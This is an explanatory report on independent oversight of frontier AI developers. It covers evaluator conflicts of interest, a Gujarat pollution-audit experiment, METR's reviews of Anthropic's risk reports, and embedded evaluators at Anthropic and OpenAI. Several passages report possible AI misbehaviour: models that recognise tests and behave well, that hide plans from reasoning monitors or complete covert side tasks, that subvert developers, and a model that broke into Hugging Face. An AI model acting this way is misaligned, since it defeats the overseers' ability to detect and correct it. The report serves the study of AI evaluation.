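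### Kinds of independence

The hardest of the five questions to answer is whether a checker is free of ties to the company, because it can depend on the company in several ways.

A company that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want standard contract terms, partly so that AI companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

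The reviewer also has a reason to please whoever pays. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding such work. Brundage and colleagues list some alternatives, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

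A company can end its relationship with an evaluator even if the evaluator is funded entirely by donations, because the evaluator still needs the company's permission to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put evaluators under unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access.

Friendships, family ties and hopes of a job are harder to see in a contract. The AI Evaluator Forum, which a group of evaluation organisations formed in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is lenient about ties to family and friends, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.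 Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Few people would trust his evaluation, even though nobody has paid him for a favourable one.

Finally, a reviewer can share the team's beliefs. Rules about conflicts of interest hardly touch this, and it is not obvious that they should.

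### A reviewer with no financial tie

A reviewer who has never taken money from an AI company may still not be independent if she trained in the same research group as members of the safety team, sees them socially, and learned which tests to trust from the same papers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

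A reviewer who has friends on the team may be reluctant to write that their work is careless. She can disclose these friendships, and the company can find another reviewer if they are close. Her assumptions are harder to deal with because she may not know she has them. If she and the team both assume that a model would reveal a harmful plan in its written reasoning, she will see nothing wrong with a safety case that depends on this. If the assumption is false, she will make the same mistake as the team, so her approval adds little on that point.

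She could still be very useful. Teams also make mistakes that have nothing to do with shared beliefs, such as leaving out an awkward result or running a weak version of an attack to meet a deadline. She has the skill to notice these mistakes and no commercial reason to overlook them, so she is an independent check on them, though not on errors that come from beliefs she shares with the team.

Disqualifying reviewers for sharing the team's beliefs would also be unwise, because many of those beliefs are what the field has learned, and excluding people who hold them would favour cranks. It would be better to keep such a reviewer and add a second with a different background, perhaps in aviation safety or statistics. The company could also ask the first reviewer to write down what evidence would convince her before she reads the company's argument.

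### The auditors of Gujarat

The ties created by choosing and paying a checker are easier to change, and a field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, shows how much difference this can make. Since 1996 the state has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and reports the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same plant for only three years in a row.

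In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules.

At these plants the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, less than proper measurements would usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

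Under the new rules, teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that their readings might be repeated. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

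The researchers expected the parts to work best together. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them, even if some of their measurements were repeated. And if the pool paid more but nobody repeated the readings, auditors could keep the extra money without changing how they worked.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that were still under it. For particulate matter (dust and soot, here from boiler chimneys), auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59 percent above it. Auditors also reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within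 the limit.

The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but didn't end them. For particulates, 39 percent of auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better firms joining the experiment.

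A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

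Honest reports reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punishes plants. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

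The experiment was too small to test each part of the package separately. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and colleges might eventually collude.

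### From pollution to judgment

Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports under the old system even though its rules prohibited them. The same audit firms became much more honest when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and repeated some of their readings. This is a good reason not to rely on professional integrity alone when an AI evaluator needs the company's approval to get more work. It doesn't show that AI evaluators are dishonest now. They seem more likely to interpret an unclear result too favorably than to make up numbers, as the Gujarat auditors seem to have done.

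The experiment depended on having something to measure. A second technician can sample the same chimney, and someone could similarly rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. But no instrument can measure whether the risk from a model is "low". A second expert's opinion would only show whether the two experts agree. Paying evaluators to match the second opinion could do harm, because they would earn more by guessing what the other expert would say, and their errors would become more alike.

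Planting errors might partly substitute for repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could likewise put a known flaw into a safety case, or train a hidden bad habit into a model, and see whether reviewers find it. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than ones nobody has imagined.

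Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of specialised organisations evaluate frontier models. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator could shut them down, so accurate reports about AI models may achieve less if nobody has similar power over the company.

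### Anthropic's rules and the rules for accountants

Anthropic's policy sets conflict-of-interest rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Financial auditing has had much longer to develop such rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

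| | Anthropic's external reviewers | Financial auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | None for the organisation, the reviewers or their managers | No direct stake in the client |
| Personal ties | No family, romantic or shared-living ties with anyone at Anthropic | Living with or dating the people under audit is generally a conflict |
| Dependence on fees | Should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies | Typical warning level of 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees from one client |
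| Other paid work for the client | No specific rule | Restrictions and disclosure |
| Moving between the two employers | No specific rule | Cooling-off periods |
| Who chooses the checker | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The client |

Anthropic's rules on money and close relationships seem to compare reasonably well with the accountants' rules. They extend to everyone above the reviewers in the reviewers' own organisation, so a reviewer's boss can't hold Anthropic shares either. But they allow ordinary friendship, however close, and sharing an office.

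The rule on fees is much looser. Taken literally, it allows an organisation to get 90 percent of its income from AI companies, because that organisation doesn't depend on them "entirely". The policy also asks more generally for reviewers with incentives to be candid, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further, saying that evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce but hard to meet, since an evaluator needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent of its fees, and there are few frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit for this reason.

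The lack of rules on reviewers taking jobs at Anthropic is a more serious gap. Anthropic describes its list of conflicts as a minimum, so it could refuse a reviewer who was negotiating for a job there. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to ask about such negotiations, or reviewers to wait before joining the company after a review.

The accountants' rules also have a large gap, because the client still hires and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. The Trust's right to approve Anthropic's reviewers partly closes this gap, but the Trust can only approve or refuse the people Anthropic proposes.

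### Expertise against independence

The main objection to stricter independence rules is that hardly anyone would be left to do the reviews. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies. Several of these companies are private, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly. A reviewer who has never worked at an AI company might be impartial but not know that a model can behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

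This objection is serious, but it doesn't justify letting anyone join an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose holding the leaders of an audit to stricter rules than the specialists who help them. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company, but someone who had recently left it could work on a narrow technical question if the connection were disclosed. The lead might then be in charge in name only while the specialist does the real work, so they suggest making leads sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. They would also let large professional firms form teams with specialist evaluators, so that no single organisation has to supply all the expertise.

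Critics such as Bak-Coleman see the existing arrangements as industry capture. Companies benefit if the only qualified reviewers are their friends and former colleagues. Disclosing these ties helps readers discount a biased report, but it doesn't make the report less biased, and readers who can't see the evidence won't know how much to discount it.

It may also be worth accepting a considerably less skilled reviewer to get an independent one, as the earlier calculation about outsiders suggests. But that calculation is about numerical estimates, and a reviewer who can't follow a safety case at all won't find the flaws in it.

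Conflict-of-interest rules differ in how much expertise they exclude. Barring everyone who has worked at a frontier company in the past five years would probably exclude many of the best reviewers, but barring reviewers from discussing a job with the company during the review and for a year afterwards would exclude very few. Replacing a reviewer who is a close friend of someone on the safety team would also lose little expertise, provided that the evaluator has other qualified staff. The shortage of experts is therefore a reason to be flexible about reviewers' past employment, but it doesn't justify leaving their future employment out of the rules.

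## Outside review of a company's written safety argument

In a document review, a company writes out its case that a model is safe, and an outside organisation reads it, asks questions and publishes an opinion. The reviewer criticises the company's argument instead of building a separate one. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

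Under its current policy, Anthropic sends the outside reviewer its Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may remove from the reviewer's copy only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect a legal right, and fear of a leak is not a sufficient reason. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. It may also divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but a reviewer who reads only the section on misalignment can't tell whether that section depends on a weak claim in another.

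The reviewer has to address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees with it, and what would reduce the risks further. The reviewer also assesses the redactions in the public version, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are sound and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement. The reviewer does this without revealing the redacted text.

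Anthropic asks for the published opinion within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision, because they approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The outside opinion can arrive five weeks or more after that decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this. A review that meets this deadline could still come after the executives' decision.

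A review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide a report meets this description, and the Trust can request a review in other cases.

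Requiring an outside reader makes sense when the public can't check the argument, but the rule has a large gap. A model that could help people make biological weapons would not trigger a mandatory review unless it had also crossed the research threshold, however much of the report Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and has so far sought reviews without being required to.

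A separate yearly outside check of Anthropic's procedures could confirm that the Risk Report reached the board, whereas a review of the report itself is supposed to catch a wrong conclusion in it.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report as practice for obligations its policy might impose later, and published an internal review and an outside review by METR with it.

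According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the full draft and a version with Anthropic's proposed redactions on 20 August 2025. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also saw the internal reviewers' draft, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

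METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. The second assumption mattered because Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

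Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details about the basis for this answer, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR didn't need a new experiment to uncover the problem.

METR was less well equipped to catch a deliberate lie. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. That person's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model. It asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the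 checklist answers so that many people could notice a false one, an easy safeguard that may have helped a little.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have misaligned tendencies that it could act on without reasoning about them in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final review listed three significant and nine minor problems. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also gave readers more information about its redactions on the differences between models.

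### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, including five passages that it left out of the public version. METR also received a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raises two major objections. METR thought the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence to establish the limits of what the model could do.

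Some of Anthropic's answers resolved METR's doubts, but one also raised a new one. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

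METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections. METR published reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the one covering the original report. Publishing both is good practice because a company should get credit for fixing its report in response to criticism, but readers should also know what it had been prepared to rely on.

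The next review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6. The survey was weaker evidence than its final count of zero out of 16 suggests, because three employees had first said that the model was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two had said that it already could be. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

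Anthropic may have been right about each of the five, but following up only with them made the result less reliable, because an employee who misread the question and answered "unlikely" would not have received a follow-up message. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when talking with colleagues, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided.

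Anthropic showed METR the questionnaire, which had a bigger problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40 percent or thought it impossible. The heading above the key question also referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer.

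One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. METR expected the company to correct the count, and again wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the expected changes.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. METR published its review in May, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

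### The October 2026 review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report using only the company's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The internal version also contained examples, missing from the public one, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

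Anthropic had acknowledged some of these uncertainties in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much these uncertainties should reduce confidence. Anthropic announced no change to its rating in response to the review. METR made minor changes to its text after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

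METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews, but its reasons changed considerably. In the 2025 pilot, it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was strong enough to support the conclusion. In 2026, it relied increasingly on evidence from outside the company's argument, or on the models' limited abilities. The reviews cover different models and risks, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's reports got worse. The models may have become harder to assess.

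### Who controls the published opinion

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's power over publication | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, test data, one interview | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
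| May 2026, automated research | Supplementary evidence, including the survey questions, and material from the March review | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | No redactions |

Anthropic never used its veto, and some of what it allowed METR to publish was embarrassing. During the two Opus 4.6 reviews, it also let METR tell the public that a review was under way. This made the veto less useful for burying criticism, because people would have noticed if no review appeared. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it. METR says that Anthropic's publication review in the pilot didn't lead it to change its conclusions or tone, and it wants companies to have only the right to make redactions in future.

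Redactions alone can leave readers dependent on the reviewer's judgment. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. An evaluator that only checks the claims a company chose to make could therefore miss the most important risks. Publishing the evidence would also help other scientists tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly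 to the company.

Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about how well a safeguard works, which other companies could use to improve their own. It is weaker for details that would help someone build a dangerous model or defeat a safeguard. Anthropic said it made the redactions in METR's October assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it to hide evidence against itself. A reviewer who can describe what kind of evidence is missing, and how much it mattered, gives readers some protection.

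### Assessing four companies at once

METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, rather than reviewing a report that each company had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on what nonpublic information METR could reveal. It then wrote a single public report.

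The companies could not veto that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The assessment wasn't tied to a product launch, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. That schedule suits risks from internal deployment, which can grow for months without a public release.

Each company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its nonpublic information, so a company that disliked its private report could have left. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

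METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design, including the right to leave silently, and some of its decisions during the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

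Each of these choices is defensible, since a pilot with no participants would have taught METR nothing, and an evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't support. But together they probably made the report less critical than one by an evaluator that companies had to admit. Avoiding comparisons also removed one of the main reasons a company might improve, which is to avoid coming last. METR stood by its conclusions and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

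### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding arrangement, the frontier AI audit. Outsiders with deep and secure access to nonpublic information would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as released products.

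The four proposed AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they look at the organisation more broadly, see more nonpublic information and depend less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels move towards continuous verification that could withstand the company's attempts to deceive the auditors.

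Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They think the higher levels need further technical and organisational work.

On this scale, METR's document reviews would probably rank near the bottom, because METR mostly had to assume that Anthropic was answering honestly. The pilot's checklist and interviews were a small step towards testing those answers. The October 2026 review had less evidence to work with, yet both reviews led to headlines that METR agreed with Anthropic. If each opinion came with an assurance level, readers could better judge how much to rely on that agreement.

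A label would also make it harder for a company to present a quick reading as an audit. But it wouldn't measure how well the reviewer reasoned. METR, for example, was able to criticize the survey because it saw the questionnaire and read it carefully, and an auditor with far more access could have missed the problem with the answer choices.

### What governments ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large frontier companies to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any, so a company could comply by disclosing that it had used none. But it prohibits materially false or misleading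 statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a legal reason not to exaggerate what their reviewers did.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so it too relies mainly on disclosure.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. They must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none.

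Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign get a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is understandable given the shortage of experts, though it may weaken their incentive to help train more. The commitment mainly concerns tests of the model. An evaluator could fulfil it by measuring what a model can do in biology, without judging whether the company's overall argument for releasing the model is sound.

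The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On this point the pledge goes further than California's law, which requires companies to disclose whether they used outsiders but doesn't require them to use any. But a pledge to work with evaluators doesn't establish what they may see and publish.

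None of these arrangements requires a company to get an outsider's approval of its written safety argument before it releases a model.

### Whether a late review is still a check

A review that arrives after a release can't prevent a mistake, but it can help someone find and report it. The company can then add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. For instance, METR recommended in March 2026 that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10 percent of use to nearly all of it. This would help even though Opus 4.6 was already in use.

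A late review can also improve the next decision, because companies reuse their methods. METR recommended that future staff surveys use neutral wording, include more people and allow an answer such as "less than 1 percent". Anthropic could apply this advice to any later model, but by the time METR published it, Anthropic had dropped the entry-level research threshold from its policy.

The audits in Gujarat also measured pollution that had already happened, yet more honest audits led to cleaner plants. The plants kept running, and a regulator could shut down the worst of them. Frontier companies also make similar decisions repeatedly, so their staff may be more careful if they know a review could criticize their work. But a late review deters carelessness only if someone will act on it. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority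 METR has. This seems too strong for document review, since METR found mistakes and Anthropic corrected some of them. But Gyges is right that METR could not have made Anthropic do anything about a model METR considered dangerous.

The four reviews show that Anthropic will revise a report under criticism, which is much easier than withdrawing a product. METR never concluded that the risk was high, so the reviews don't show how the company would respond to such a finding.

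A reviewer who reports late also answers a different question from the one the company faced, because the reviewer has evidence that didn't exist when the company decided to release the model. METR said in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. Such a record is weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first two months would still cause none in that time 99 times out of 100. Public use is better evidence about what a model can do, because many people would have tried to automate their research with it and, if it could do so, some would have reported success.

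A late reviewer should therefore answer separately whether the model now seems safe and whether the company had enough evidence when it decided. METR came close in its May review, which accepted the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. If METR had published only the first answer, Anthropic's original judgment would have looked better than it was.

The review has to come before the model gets access that makes irreversible harms possible, such as theft of the model or sabotage of the systems used to train its successors. That often means before internal deployment. METR submitted its finished review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report to Anthropic three weeks after receiving the report. A company that wanted such an opinion in time could hold the model back for about that long, or ask outsiders to criticise its tests and surveys during training.

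## Evaluators working inside the company

Outsiders can give an opinion before a decision if they are already working inside the company when it trains the model. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with nearly the same access to a company's internal systems and staff as an employee. A document reviewer starts from the company's argument and asks for more evidence where it looks weak, while an embedded evaluator can also look for problems that the company left out or never noticed. Government supervisors work inside large banks in much the same way, but they have a legal right to be there and can order changes, whereas an embedded evaluator is there by agreement with the company.

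Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that in the past, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so outsiders might never have tested it. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who can only send questions to a model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where employees use the model.

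METR still worked largely from outside Anthropic when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR ten working days with the model, its models' scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off.

### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did.

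On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are better than those for the October review of Anthropic's misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to that review before the announcement, and Anthropic could have blocked it.

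METR published its principles for such work on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its approach to transparency, METR may disclose whether a company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. The second disclosure is more useful, because a reader who learns only that a report contains redactions can't tell whether the company removed a server's name or the main reason for the conclusion.

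### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each organisation has its own subject, and receives the models, source code, training data or monitoring records that OpenAI thinks the subject requires.

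A team of six at Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo has broken this down into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Evidence could contradict any of these claims, which makes them much easier to assess than a rating of "low". They partly address Cotra's complaint that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify.

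METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in training, so it can examine problems that appear before the model is deployed even internally. It can also decide for itself what to look for within that run.

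Goodfire's work is harder to describe as a check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. It probably is, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

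The pilot's rules on talking to employees drew the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx objects to such limits because employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee who wants to complain about a manager is unlikely to do so if the company will hear about the meeting first.

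Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule reasonably keeps gossip out of the reports, but asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI what someone said, and with a short list of approved contacts, managers could often guess who said it.

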